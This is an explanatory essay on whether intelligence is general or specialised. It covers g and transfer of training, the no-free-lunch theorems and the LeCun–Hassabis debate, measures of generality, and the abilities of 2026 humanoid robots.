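Kovacs and Conway (2019) explain the correlations by a bottleneck. In their *process overlap theory*, a test of verbal or spatial reasoning requires verbal or spatial skills as well as some of a set of *executive processes*, which keep a person's attention on the task and protect what she is holding in mind from distraction. Someone who loses track of what she is doing will fail both verbal and spatial problems, however good her vocabulary or her sense of space. Strength in one element can make up for weakness in another in Thomson's model, where a test score is a sum, but often cannot in Kovacs and Conway's. They compare *g* to socioeconomic status, which summarises a person's income, education and occupation but does not cause them.

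### What correlations leave open

Kovacs and Conway point out that a general factor follows mathematically whenever all the correlations in a table are positive, so finding one is no evidence for the first explanation over the other three. Bartholomew, Allerhand and Deary (2013), in *Measuring mental capacity*, compared a modern version of Thomson's model with Spearman's and found the two statistically indistinguishable. The simplest mutualism model also implies exactly the same correlations as a single factor with equal loadings, but other versions of it do not. For example, if abilities were arranged in a circle and each helped only its neighbours, the correlations would have a pattern that no factor model reproduces. Data can therefore sometimes rule out a particular version of a theory.

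Kovacs and Conway also cite the finding that scores on different tests correlate more strongly among people with low overall scores than among people with high ones. This fits a bottleneck well, since people with good executive processes are limited mainly by their more specific skills. Selection by total score, which was a concern with the decathletes, does not easily explain the difference, because selecting low scorers should weaken the correlations about as much as selecting high scorers does.

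Thomson's theory does not easily explain results on memory for digits. Scores for repeating a list forwards and backwards correlate only modestly, although the two tasks seem to share most of their elements, while some apparently unrelated tests correlate strongly. Critics also argue that if tests share so many elements, brain damage should impair performance broadly, but its effects are sometimes very specific.

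The four explanations differ more clearly in what they predict about practice. If people differ in a single capacity, practice that raises it should improve scores on every test, but practising a skill specific to one test should improve only that test. On Thomson's theory, practice should improve other tests to the extent that they use the practised elements. Process overlap theory implies that better executive processes would raise scores on a wide range of tests, but a bigger vocabulary would not. In the simple mutualism model, a gain in any ability slightly raises all the others. If lessons permanently raised one of the 16 abilities by six points, each of the others would eventually rise by one point.

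### Flynn's decathlon and children's test scores

James Flynn, who became known for documenting the rise in IQ scores during the twentieth century, argued that a general factor is a poor guide to which skills will improve together. In a lecture, Flynn, in *Beyond the Flynn Effect*, imagines a factor analysis of the decathlon in which the 100 metres, the hurdles and the high jump all have large and similar loadings on a general factor. (All the correlations among real college decathletes are positive, so this is a reasonable starting point.)

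Then the public becomes obsessed with the 100 metres, and young people want to be sprinters. Over 30 years, average performance rises by one standard deviation in the 100 metres and half a standard deviation in the hurdles, but does not improve in the high jump. Someone repeats the factor analysis and finds the same general factor as before, because the best athletes are still above average in all the events, by about as much as their predecessors were.

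Flynn thinks a coach would not be surprised. A hurdler needs speed between the hurdles, but she also has to control her stride so that she always takes off from the same foot. A high jumper who runs at the bar as fast as she can will mistime the jump and cannot turn all her forward speed into height. Sprinting and high jumping go together because the same people tend to be good at both, but past a certain point, improving at one does not help with the other.

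His real example is the Wechsler Intelligence Scale for Children, a widely used test made up of separate subtests. These are some of the gains American children made between 1947 and 2002, in points on the usual IQ scale, where the standard deviation is 15:

| Subtest | What the child does | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Similarities | Explains what two things have in common | 23.85 |
| Block Design | Arranges blocks to match a pattern | 15.90 |
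| Vocabulary | Explains words | 4.40 |
| Arithmetic | Solves problems with numbers | 2.30 |
| Information | Answers general knowledge questions | 2.15 |

Similarities, Vocabulary, Arithmetic and Information all load heavily on *g*, and at any one time a child who does well on one of them tends to do well on the rest. Yet the gain on Similarities was about five times the gain on Vocabulary and ten times the gain on Arithmetic. (In a later essay, Cato Unbound's *Shattering Intelligence*, Flynn puts the Arithmetic gain at 4 points, which makes no difference to the argument.)

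In the magazine article *Solving the IQ Puzzle*, Flynn attributes the gain on Similarities to the spread of scientific habits of thought. One question of this type is how a dog and a rabbit are alike. Flynn thinks a boy in 1900 would have answered that dogs are for hunting rabbits, which scores nothing, while a boy in 2007 answers that both are mammals and gets full marks. This habit does not help him work out the price of seven toys when four cost six dollars.

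Scores on Raven's Progressive Matrices, a test in which people complete a pattern of shapes, correlate with scores in arithmetic. Since about 1991, many American schools had been giving children puzzles of this kind in the hope of improving their mathematics. Flynn estimated that Americans had gained about 27 points on Raven's over the same 55 years. Their arithmetic scores had barely changed, so he thought the schools were wasting their time.

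Linda Gottfredson, a professor of education and a defender of *g*, replied in Cato Unbound's *Shattering Logic to Explain the Flynn Effect* that Flynn makes his case "mostly by appeal to analogy (usually sports)". She also accused him of confusing averages with correlations. Tall people tend to be heavier, and if everybody gained ten pounds, the correlation between height and weight would not change. Likewise, a rise in the average score on Similarities does not affect that test's correlation with Vocabulary, which remains high, so in her view Flynn had not "shattered" *g* as he often claimed.

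Gottfredson is right about averages, and Flynn invited her reply by talking of shattering. But his decathlon example supports the same point as her example of the ten pounds. The general factor stays the same over the 30 years, so it could not have predicted which events would improve. The charge of arguing by analogy is fair for the high jump, because Flynn invented those numbers, but the children's scores are real.

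Flynn's figures show that two correlated skills can move separately for half a century, but they don't show how training one affects the other. Gottfredson suggests that *g* may not have risen at all, and that the gains may reflect some narrower ability. It is also doubtful that Similarities measured the same thing in both generations, since the pattern of gains does not fit a rise in the ability that the subtests share. American childhood also changed a great deal between 1947 and 2002. Practice with abstract patterns could have improved children's arithmetic while something else, such as less practice in mental calculation, made it worse, leaving the average unchanged.

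### Experiments with practice

Thorndike and Woodworth (1901), in *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function*, studied training directly, using simple tasks. In one experiment, people practised marking every word on a printed page that contained both an *e* and an *s* until they had become much faster. They were tested on marking other words before and after the training. In the first part of the paper, which describes work with six people, Thorndike and Woodworth concluded that practice spreads only where two tasks share "identical elements", and that improving one skill may even damage a similar one. The sample was very small, but the idea lasted, and it is close to Thomson's explanation of the correlations, which Thorndike also came to support.

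Later researchers distinguish *near transfer*, to tasks much like the trained one, from *far transfer*, to tasks that have little obviously in common with it. They have most often tested far transfer with chess, music and working memory, because people who are good at these do better than average on intelligence tests. The studies usually compare children who get lessons with children who don't, and express the difference in improvement as a fraction of a standard deviation.

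A meta-analysis described in *Does chess instruction improve mathematical problem-solving ability?* found that chess instruction had an average benefit of 0.34 standard deviations, or about five IQ points, with 0.38 for mathematics and 0.25 for literacy. But in most of the studies, the other children carried on with their normal lessons. The chess players had a new activity, a new teacher and perhaps an expectation that they would become cleverer, any of which could raise their scores for a while. An *active control group*, which spends the same time on something equally engaging, lets researchers separate these effects from those of chess.

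The same article reports two experiments with such groups. In the larger one, 233 primary school pupils had 25 hours of chess, 25 hours of draughts or no extra activity. The three groups did not differ significantly in mathematical problem-solving afterwards.

Sala and Gobet (2017), in *Does Far Transfer Exist?*, combined studies of chess, music and working-memory training and found that better-designed studies reported smaller benefits. *Cognitive and academic benefits of music training with children* (2020) recounts that the average benefit across 38 studies of music lessons, with 3,085 participants, was 0.16 standard deviations, but around zero in studies that had active control groups and assigned children at random. Sala and Gobet's later review, *Cognitive Training* (2022), estimates that far transfer from working-memory training, video games and music is close to zero when compared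 with active controls. There are still too few good studies of chess for a reliable estimate, though those that exist suggest the same.

Sala and Gobet did much of this work themselves, and most researchers who have run trials of music lessons are more hopeful than they are. A true effect of 0.05 or 0.1 standard deviations would also be hard to tell from zero. This matters for the mutualism model because it predicts that a gain of 0.6 in one ability would raise each of the others by only 0.1. The results do count against the larger benefits often claimed for chess and music. *There is No Supporting Evidence for a Far Transfer* (2024), a review of general perceptual and cognitive training for athletes, reaches a similar conclusion about sport.

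The failure of working-memory training is the most surprising, given how closely working memory is related to reasoning. If executive processes limit performance on most tests, improving them should raise scores on all sorts of tests. Perhaps the training does not improve them, and people only learn tricks for the exercises they practise. That would be consistent with Kovacs and Conway's theory, but it would also mean that nobody has yet found a short course of exercises that improves executive processes.

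### The effect of schooling

The best evidence that training can have broad effects comes from ordinary schools. Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob, in *How Much Does Education Improve Intelligence?* (2018), combined 42 data sets covering more than 600,000 people. Clever children tend to stay at school longer, so they used only studies designed to account for this. Some adjusted for earlier test scores. Others compared people who were at school before and after a government raised the leaving age, or children born just before and after the cut-off date for starting school. Each extra year of education raised IQ by one to five points, depending on the method.

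Even one point a year adds up over a school career, and Gottfredson was too quick to say in 2007 that socio-educational enrichment was already known not to raise IQ. But a year of school, unlike 25 hours of chess, includes hundreds of hours of reading, doing arithmetic, learning new words, and sitting still to answer questions, and an IQ test contains similar problems. A child could improve on many subtests because she had practised something close to each of them, with little transfer from one to another.

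An earlier study by Ritchie, Timothy Bates and Ian Deary supports this reading. They followed 1,091 Scottish people who had taken an intelligence test at 11 and took a set of mental tests at about 70. Those with more education did better in old age than their childhood scores predicted, but the model that fitted the data best was one in which education improved particular skills directly, without raising the general factor, *g*. Schooling was not assigned at random, so the result is not conclusive, but it does show that total IQ can rise without a rise in *g*.

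None of this conflicts with Spearman's table. In the model he started from, two tests that each have a loading of 0.7 correlate at 0.49. If everyone practises the first test and improves only in the part specific to it, everyone's scores on that test might rise by a standard deviation while their scores on the second stay the same. The correlation would still be 0.49. Similarly, the four pupils' running times still predicted their swimming times after practice that made nobody swim faster.

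## What theory says about specialists and generalists

Thorndike thought that practice at one task helps with another only where the two share elements. In 1996, David Wolpert proved something similar about machine learning. If every conceivable problem is equally likely, the examples a learner has seen carry no information about the ones it has not seen, so no learning method does better than guessing. He and William Macready published a version for search in 1997. Some researchers cite these *no-free-lunch theorems* as a reason to build specialists.

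### Three mushrooms

A small example shows why the theorem for learning is true. Suppose there are three kinds of mushroom, each either edible or not, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 ways to label them. A learner finds out whether the first two kinds are edible and has to predict the third.

Whatever the first two labels are, two of the eight labellings fit them, one in which the third mushroom is edible and one in which it is not. If all eight labellings are equally likely, any prediction about the third mushroom has a 50 per cent chance of being right. The argument also works with more mushrooms, because for every labelling that makes a prediction right, there is another that differs only in the predicted label and makes it wrong.

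The table compares two rules, the copier and the contrarian. When the first two mushrooms are alike, the copier predicts that the third will be the same, and the contrarian predicts the opposite. When the first two differ, both predict yes.

| First two | Third | Copier | Contrarian | Equal chances | Unequal chances |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes, yes | yes | right | wrong | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| yes, yes | no | wrong | right | 1/8 | 1/12 |
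| yes, no | yes | right | right | 1/8 | 1/12 |
| yes, no | no | wrong | wrong | 1/8 | 1/12 |
| no, yes | yes | right | right | 1/8 | 1/12 |
| no, yes | no | wrong | wrong | 1/8 | 1/12 |
| no, no | yes | wrong | right | 1/8 | 1/12 |
| no, no | no | right | wrong | 1/8 | 1/4 |

With equal chances, each rule is right in four cases out of eight. The last column describes a slightly more orderly world, in which the two labellings where all the mushrooms are alike have a chance of 1/4 each and the other six have 1/12 each. After two edible mushrooms, the chance that the third is edible is now

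*(1/4) / (1/4 + 1/12) = 3/4*

Over all eight cases, the copier is now right two-thirds of the time and the contrarian one-third, so even a small amount of order can make one way of learning right twice as often as another.

Wolpert and Macready's version concerns programs that search for the best of many options, such as the cheapest delivery route. All search methods that never check the same option twice do equally well on average across every possible arrangement of costs. For example, suppose each of three boxes may hold a coin, and all eight arrangements are equally likely. Someone who opens two boxes will find one coin on average, whichever box she starts with and however she chooses the next.

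### What the theorems rule out

Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and a colleague (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, use the theorems to argue that AI should specialise. They reason that an algorithm succeeds by fitting its target problem, so no system could meet a definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI) that covers everything computable.

They are right about that, since no rule for the mushrooms can be right in all eight cases. But by the same theorems, specialists also do no better than guessing when every problem counts equally. The copier is right both when all the mushrooms are edible and when none are, and its success in one case doesn't reduce its success in the other. It fails when the third mushroom is the odd one out, which seldom happens in the orderly world. The theorems imply a trade-off between each problem and its mirror image,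 but not between chess and translation, or between any other two tasks that people want done.

How much this matters depends on whether real problems resemble the orderly world. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argue in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that they do. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of data is the length of the shortest program, in some fixed programming language, that outputs it. A million alternating ones and zeros have low complexity, because a one-line program can print them. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has no description much shorter than itself, because at most one in 512 strings of a given length can be shortened by ten bits or more.

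If all labellings were equally likely, almost no problem would therefore have a pattern to learn. Real data do tend to have patterns. When Goldblum and colleagues trained neural networks on tables and photographs, they could use most of the networks to compress the labels far below the length that random labels would need.

The researchers also tested whether one kind of learner could find patterns in very different kinds of data. They took a type of network designed for photographs and trained it on tables, including records of flight delays and of clicks on advertisements. They turned each row of a table into a picture, with one pixel for each column. Neighbouring pixels in these pictures are unrelated, so the network's built-in assumptions about photographs did not help. It still predicted the labels well, and the researchers attribute nearly all of this success to a preference for simple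 solutions.

Language models show the same bias towards simplicity. GPT-3 gave much higher probabilities to number sequences with short rules, such as 0, 3, 8, 15, where the number at position n, counting from zero, is n × (n + 2). Even before any training, a GPT-2 network with random settings tended to produce simple, repetitive sequences.

Engineers often choose a specialised method to suit a problem. Goldblum and colleagues calculate that a program could make this choice too. It could test 100 million models on 20,000 examples and pick the best, with a better than 99 per cent chance that that model's error rate on new examples would be within 3.4 percentage points of its error rate in the test.

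This is a convincing answer to anyone who argues for specialists from the no-free-lunch theorems alone. The datasets were ones that somebody had thought worth predicting, but the same is true of the tasks people give to AI. A more important limit is that the researchers trained a new network for each table, so each network was still a specialist. Their experiment shows that one method of learning can suit many problems, but not whether a single network should learn all the tasks at once. Goldfeder and colleagues have other arguments on that question.

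### Limited resources and conflicting tasks

One of these arguments is that a system with a finite amount of energy has less for each task as it takes on more of them, and with infinitely many tasks the share of each falls to zero. Goldfeder and colleagues compare this to evolution, where a generalist species has traits suited to several environments but never the ideal combination for any one of them.

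This assumes that the tasks have nothing in common. Suppose learning a task takes 100 units of effort, of which 90 go on knowledge that ten different tasks all need, such as how to read, and 10 on knowledge specific to that task. Ten specialists would need 1,000 units altogether, but one generalist could learn all ten tasks with 90 + 10 × 10 = 190. If the tasks shared nothing, the total would be 1,000 either way. Someone who cares about only one task could still spend all 190 units on it, and would probably get a better system for that task than the generalist. So the argument from resources still holds for someone who needs only one task done, but it is much weaker when they need many.

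The other argument is that transfer between tasks can be negative. A neural network learns through many small changes to its *parameters*, the numbers that determine its output, each in the direction that most quickly reduces its errors. If two tasks need the same parameter to move in opposite directions, progress on one undoes progress on the other. A network may also be too small to hold everything that both tasks require, so learning one leaves less room for the other.

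A network with a single parameter shows when this happens. Suppose that the ideal values of the parameter for two tasks are a distance *d* apart, and that the training data for each task give an estimate of its ideal value with a random error of variance *v*. A network trained on one task has an average squared error of *v*. One trained on both settles halfway between the two estimates, and its average squared error on each task is

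*v/2 + d²/4*

The first term is smaller than *v* because the random errors in the two estimates partly cancel, and the second is the error that the compromise adds.

| Distance between ideal values (*d*) | Noise in the data (*v*) | Error when trained on one task | Error when trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 0.51 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 3 |

Training on both tasks helps whenever *d²* is less than *2v*, which happens when the tasks are similar or the data are poor. The tasks in the last row are as different as those in the second, but the data are so noisy that training on both still helps. With enough extra data, *v* would fall and the specialist would do better.

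All this assumes the network must use the same value for both tasks. If it has a second parameter and can tell which task it is doing, it can keep a separate value for each, and the conflict disappears. Many large models do something similar by sending each query to a specialised subset of their parameters. Goldfeder and colleagues regard such designs as an admission that specialisation works best. Perhaps it does inside the network, but the user still has one system that can do many tasks. In theory, then, transfer can help or harm, and only training experiments can show which is more common.

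### The exchange between LeCun and Hassabis

LeCun had put his view more bluntly on a podcast in December 2025. The Decoder reported him as saying that people use "general intelligence" to mean human-level intelligence, but that human intelligence is highly specialised and only seems general to us. He gave chess as an example, saying that "we suck at it" because playing well requires searching an enormous tree of possible moves, and people do not have enough memory to search it widely.

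Hassabis accused LeCun of confusing general with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in what it learns, and he referred to the no-free-lunch theorem himself. But he called brains "extremely general" because, in theory, such a system can learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. He was thinking of the *Turing machine*, an idealised computer with unlimited memory that can carry out any computation that any other computer can. In his view, human brains and large AI models are approximate Turing machines. He found it amazing that people whose brains evolved for hunting and gathering had invented chess at all, along with science and the Boeing 747.

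Goldfeder and colleagues replied that people have neither universal nor general intelligence. They define universal intelligence as the ability to act intelligently in every computable environment, and they take Hassabis's "general intelligence" to mean the ability to adapt to any computable task, given time and resources. Even if the brain is roughly a Turing machine, which they think is far from obvious, its memory, time and attention are finite, so it can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

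LeCun's side is certainly right about the fraction. The answers to 20 yes/no questions can distinguish about a million mushrooms, and the number of ways to label them all is about 2 to the power of a million, which has more than 315,000 digits. Storing a typical labelling takes about a million bits of memory. With 30 questions it takes about a billion bits, and with 100 it would take far more than any brain could hold. But nearly all of these labellings have no pattern, and nobody would want to learn them. By counting every possible problem equally, LeCun's side makes the same unrealistic assumption as the no-free-lunch theorems.

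Hassabis's standard, by contrast, is too easy to meet. An old desktop computer with unlimited extra memory would meet it, although somebody would have to program it for each task. Large AI models don't quite meet it. Goldblum and colleagues point out that transformers, the networks used in most language models, are not Turing machines even when they write out their reasoning, because they can take only a limited amount of text into account. But every real computer has finite memory, so this is a minor objection. How much a system can learn with the time and data it has matters more.

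The two sides hold fairly similar views on this. Goldfeder and colleagues want the field to replace AGI with a goal they call *superhuman adaptable intelligence*, a system that can learn to outdo people at any task they can do, and to do useful tasks they can't. They would measure such a system by how quickly it learns. They say the name matters because researchers who think of humans as general may aim only to imitate them. But few people would call a system that could learn all of this a specialist, and its way of learning would have to work for every human task.

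### Generality as an average

Researchers need a definition they can apply to settle how general a system is. The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes an intelligence as more general if it can predict and steer events across a wider range of environments, but Yudkowsky and Soares admit they have no way to quantify environments.

In 2007, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed measuring an agent's general intelligence by adding up how well it would do in every environment that a computer could simulate, with simpler environments counting for more. Each extra bit in the shortest program that describes an environment halves its weight, so an environment that needs ten more bits than another counts for about a thousandth as much. Because of this weighting, the no-free-lunch theorems do not apply, and a learner that expects simple patterns will score well.

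Goldfeder and colleagues reject this definition because no system with finite resources could do well across so many environments. Their objection seems too strict, since marathon times show who is faster even though nobody can finish instantly. A more serious problem is that no program can calculate Kolmogorov complexity in general, so nobody can work out the exact weights. Legg and Hutter acknowledged that turning their definition into a test would be difficult in practice.

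Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, define generality as a system's expected performance on a task drawn at random from some chosen range, which is much easier to estimate. They argue that testing a system on *n* tasks instead of one divides the likely error by about √*n*, so 25 tasks would cut it to a fifth. Their final formula also implies that enough data on each task would make the error arbitrarily small. This does not follow from the previous step of their proof, where part of the error depends only on the number of tasks. A million games of chess would measure skill at chess very accurately, but would still be a sample of one task. The calculation also requires tasks to be chosen at random, so it does not apply to Deep Blue, whose builders chose chess deliberately.

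### Generality as efficient learning

Chollet objects that averages of this kind measure skill, which engineers can raise by giving a system more built-in knowledge or training data. He would measure intelligence by how efficiently a system learns new skills over a range of tasks, taking into account what it knew at the start, how much experience it needed and how much the new situations differed from the old ones.

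His imaginary program that looks up the closest stored match shows why a test has to take experience into account. Suppose a video game has two controls, each with a setting from 0 to 1, and a stored response is good enough only for situations in the same tenth of each range. The program needs 10 × 10 = 100 examples to play the game perfectly. With six controls it needs a million, and with 12, a trillion. The millionth example adds no more new situations than the first. Once it had enough examples, the program would get full marks on a test of skill but very few on a test of learning efficiency.

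Knowledge that engineers put in by hand can mislead testers in the same way. Chollet therefore wants tests to include tasks that are new to both the developers and the system. A program that plays noughts and crosses by working through every possible position has no new situations to handle, so in his terms it does not generalise at all. A program that has learned to tell cats from dogs generalises locally if it can do so in photographs it has not seen before. Making coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen takes broader generalisation, and Chollet reserves "generality" for the human ability to take on entirely new kinds of task.

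Goldfeder and colleagues say their definition is closest to Chollet's, although they object to his use of the word "general". They measure speed of learning, without his allowance for what the system already knew. This could matter, because a model that has read thousands of chess books may learn a variant of chess very quickly without being an especially efficient learner. But speed is easier to measure, because it is very hard to establish what is new to a model trained on a large part of the internet.

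### Separating generality from capability

Two systems can have the same average score for very different reasons. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2021), in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, proposed a measure that tells them apart. They first arrange the problems by difficulty, *h*, and write *ψ(h)* for the share of problems of difficulty *h* that an agent solves. They then define

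*capability: Ψ = ∫ ψ(h) dh*

*spread: S = √(2M − Ψ²), where M = ∫ h ψ(h) dh*

*generality: Γ = 1/S*

Capability, *Ψ*, is the area under the curve of *ψ(h)*. The quantity *M* is larger when more of the agent's successes are on difficult problems. If an agent solves every problem up to a certain difficulty and none beyond it, *M* is *Ψ²/2*, so the agent's spread is zero and its generality is infinite. Any other agent with the same capability must fail some problems below that difficulty and solve some above it, which increases both *M* and the spread.

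A hypothetical mathematics test has equal numbers of problems at every difficulty from 0 to 10, half of them in algebra and half in geometry. An all-rounder who solves every problem up to difficulty 4, half of those between 4 and 6, and none above 6 scores 50 per cent. An algebraist who solves all the algebra and none of the geometry gets the same score.

| | All-rounder | Algebraist |
|---|---|---|
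| Capability, *Ψ* | 4 + 0.5 × 2 = 5 | 0.5 × 10 = 5 |
| *M* | 8 + 5 = 13 | 0.5 × 50 = 25 |
| Spread, *S* | √(26 − 25) = 1 | √(50 − 25) = 5 |
| Generality, *Γ* | 1 | 0.2 |

The two are equally capable, but the all-rounder is five times as general. A system that failed every problem below difficulty 5 and solved every problem above it would also score 50 per cent, but its generality would be only 0.14.

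When the spread is zero, an agent's success at one problem shows that it can solve every easier one. This inference is almost as safe for the all-rounder, but the algebraist can solve the hardest algebra problem on the test and fail the easiest geometry problem.

Unlike the general factor in mental tests, this measure applies to a single person or machine. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues gave 23 maze puzzles to 496 people and found no dominant general factor, as none explained more than 12.3 per cent of the variance. Some participants were still very general, solving the easier mazes consistently and failing only the harder ones. Capability and generality were almost uncorrelated (0.03). In a separate comparison, on 25 puzzles that involved continuing a series of letters, a computer program was more capable than one of the human participants but less general.

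These results depend on how researchers define difficulty. They can base it on the problem itself, such as the size of a maze, or on how many test-takers fail. If the test-takers are human and different problems are hard for a machine than for people, the machine will have a large spread, even if it solves everything up to some level of difficulty, as measured for that machine.

These measures also depend on which problems are in the test. If the mathematics test had contained only algebra, the algebraist would have solved everything, with infinite generality and a spread of zero. A chess program could get the same result on a test containing only chess problems.

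## Machines built or trained for one task

A jet car would get a perfect result on a test consisting only of long, flat desert courses. In October 1997 the British car Thrust SSC averaged 763 miles an hour over a measured mile in Nevada, about 27 times the top speed of the sprinter Usain Bolt. It needed miles of dry lakebed and parachutes to slow it down, and it could not have climbed a kerb. Designers of fast vehicles gain speed by giving up nearly everything else that legs can do. Wheels waste little energy on a smooth surface, but somebody has to build that surface or find a natural one.

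A humanoid robot's abilities are easier to misjudge than a car's because the robot has arms and legs. A person who can run a half-marathon can usually also carry a tray and open a door, so people may expect the same of a robot that can run one.

### Robots that run

In 2025, 21 humanoid robots started a half-marathon in Beijing and only six finished (Mukherjee, 2026, *Today I learned 21 humanoid robots ran a half marathon alongside humans*). According to China Today's *Showcasing Chinese technological speed* (2026), operators had to guide the robots throughout, and all six finishers took more than two and a half hours. At the next race, in April 2026, a robot called Flash steered itself round the course and beat the human world record by almost seven minutes.

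Robot sprinters improved just as fast. The table combines the half-marathon times with results from the World Humanoid Robot Games, held in Beijing each August since 2025. The Games results come from People's Daily Online's *Games close, China’s humanoid robots race on* (2026).

| Event | Best robot, 2025 | Best robot, 2026 | Human world record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 metres | 21.50 s | 8.64 s | 9.58 s |
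| 400 metres | 1 min 28.03 s | 38.15 s | 43.03 s |
| Half-marathon | over 2 h 30 min | 50 min 26 s | 57 min 20 s |

Robots and people race under different rules, so their times are only roughly comparable. Tiangong robots set both 2026 sprint records, which suggests that robots that are fast over one distance tend to be fast over another, as decathletes do.

Stopping was harder for the robots than running. CP24's *Robots can outrun humans, but can they plug in a cable?* (2026) describes sprinters slamming into a thick mat the organisers had placed a few metres past the finish. Only one team completed the 4 × 100-metre relay and reached the final, which it won in 4 minutes and 11 seconds. Four runs of 8.64 seconds would take about 35 seconds. The team presumably spent much of the extra time handing over the baton and avoiding collisions on a track 2.1 metres wide.

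Even different distances pose different engineering problems. Tien Kung Omni won the 400 metres for smaller robots. Its engineers had planned for it to swing its arms as people do, but during training in a simulator it learned to run with its hands up near its face. Han Gang, one of the engineers, said in Global Times' *Robot's viral 'face-covering' sprint at 2nd World Humanoid Robot Games is 'spontaneous'* (2026) that fast arm swings overheat the shoulder joints, and the robot could not have kept them up for the full 400 metres. He said engineers worry more about the hips in a half-marathon.

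The 2026 games also included 21 practical contests, in places such as hotels, factories and homes. Xinhua's *Humanoid robot games put real-world skills to the test* (2026) reports that in the restaurant contest, a robot had to turn a microwave's dial to five minutes and lost points only if it was off by more than a minute. The household contest gave points for tidying a living room, folding clothes, and washing and hanging laundry. A robot also had to stop when asked, fetch a parcel and then resume its work. Tao's *Robots make beds, shelve books as China's robot games leave stadium* (2026) reports that the organisers halved the weight of the whole run if a person stepped in to help.

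A gold medal at these contests shows only that a robot beat the others. The firefighting contest gives a better idea of how capable the robots are in absolute terms. eWeek's *23 Humanoid Robot Teams Test Firefighting Skills* (2026) reports that nine of 12 teams failed to complete a simulated mission and the other three finished within the 30 minutes allowed.

These results don't show whether the sprinters could have done the chores, because most never tried. But their makers' choices offer some evidence, since X-Humanoid, which built Tien Kung Omni, entered a different, wheeled robot in the practical contests.

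### Why running turned out to be easier than laundry

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was comparatively easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, but very hard to give them a one-year-old's skills of perception and movement. He attributed this pattern, now known as *Moravec's paradox*, to evolution. Evolution has refined sight and movement in animals over hundreds of millions of years, so people see and move without noticing how much work their brains are doing. Abstract reasoning evolved recently, and people do it slowly and with effort. The effort a task seems to take people is therefore a poor guide to how hard it is for a machine.

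Running was on Moravec's list of hard things, and robots can now do it faster than people. Handling objects remains hard. Kanishka Rao, an engineer at Google DeepMind, explains the difference to Rogers in *Google DeepMind wants to build an AI brain that can jump*. To do a backflip, a robot has to understand its own body, but to scramble eggs it also has to understand the world outside.

A second explanation is how robots practise. In *reinforcement learning*, a program tries out actions, receives a numerical reward for good results, and adjusts itself to choose rewarded actions more often. This takes a great many attempts, so engineers prefer to run it in a simulator, where a fall does no damage. The *sim-to-real gap* is the difference between a robot's performance in the simulator and its performance in reality.

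For walking, the gap between simulation and reality can be very small. Lee (2026), in *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities*, recounts that the company Figure gave simulated robots years' worth of practice in a few hours and then transferred the result to a real robot, which walked without further adjustment. Lee cites Brian Machado, the head of another robot company, who points out that "the floor doesn't do anything". A hammer, however, turns and slips in the hand, and if the simulator gets the friction slightly wrong, the robot may learn a grip that works only in simulation.

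Lee illustrates this with a 2017 video of a simulated robot hand that learned by trial and error to hold a hammer very awkwardly. Because the hand is simulated, the video does not show a skill failing in the real world. A 2018 experiment at OpenAI measured the gap between simulated and real performance. Researchers trained a program in simulation to turn a block in a five-fingered hand to one requested position after another. Each run ended when the program dropped the block, got stuck or reached 50 successes. The median was 50 successes in simulation and 13 on a real hand.

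To reach even a median of 13 on the real hand, the researchers randomly varied the friction, the weight of the block and other features of the simulator during training, so that the program could not depend on particular values. When they kept these features fixed, the median was zero. Simulated practice can therefore carry over to handling real objects, but in this case most of the skill was lost, even with a single block and a great deal of preparation.

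Household tasks have a further difficulty, which is their length. Suppose that doing the laundry takes 40 separate actions and a robot succeeds at each of them 98 per cent of the time. If one failure ruins the job, its chance of finishing is

*0.98⁴⁰ ≈ 0.45*

If the robot notices each failure and can try that action once more, an action fails only when both attempts do, which happens 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004 of the time. The chance of finishing rises to

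*0.9996⁴⁰ ≈ 0.98*

This assumes that the second attempt is no harder than the first, which may not be true if the shirt is now on the floor. It still shows why recovering from mistakes matters so much to roboticists. Jonathan Roberts, of Queensland University of Technology, thinks the hardest part of such work is recognising that something has gone wrong and deciding what to do next. A sprinter on an empty track rarely has to do either. According to The Conversation's *Humanoid robots can sprint and box* (2026), no robot could reliably do the laundry from basket to ironing board as of October 2026.

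A specialised robot can do part of the work of folding laundry. *Robots are finally folding towels* (DeGeurin, 2026) describes a robot made by the French company Gobano Robotics that spent an 18-hour shift in an industrial laundry picking white towels from a heap and folding them. The company reports that the robot succeeded 99.5 per cent of the time, at 68 per cent of a human worker's pace. It can correct some of its own mistakes. But it folded only white towels, which are all roughly the same shape and, unlike shirts, have no sleeves.

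### Robots that learn from one another

Other engineers are trying to build robots that can do many tasks. They train one neural network on records of many robots doing many tasks, often starting from a model already trained on text and pictures from the internet. This kind of network, called a *vision-language-action model*, takes in camera images and an instruction such as "put the cup on the shelf", and produces movements.

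Differences between robots' bodies make it difficult to transfer skills from one to another. A robot arm bolted to a table can reach forward without risk, but a humanoid has to shift its weight as it reaches or it will fall. In the Open X-Embodiment project, researchers at 21 institutions pooled data from 22 kinds of robot. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that a model trained on the pooled data beat the original method in four of five settings where little data was available. Where data was plentiful, it did no better than a model trained for the one robot.

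The network with a single parameter that learned two tasks at once followed the same pattern. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), a report on a Google DeepMind model, describes a similar result. The researchers tested each of three robots on tasks for which only another robot had supplied data. Models trained on a single kind of robot did badly. Adding the other robots' data helped most on a humanoid, because it had little data of its own, and least on a two-armed robot that already had plenty. A training procedure meant to match movements across bodies increased the benefit, but less for the humanoid, whose body differed most from the others.

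Several teams have measured such gains in 2026:

| Work | Test | Without the sharing method | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| *World Action Models* | Progress on new tasks, after adding 10–20 minutes of another robot's video | 38.3% | 55.4% |
| *LAP* | Success at six tasks on three kinds of robot not used in training | 0% for openly available models, about 25% for the best alternatives | over 50% |

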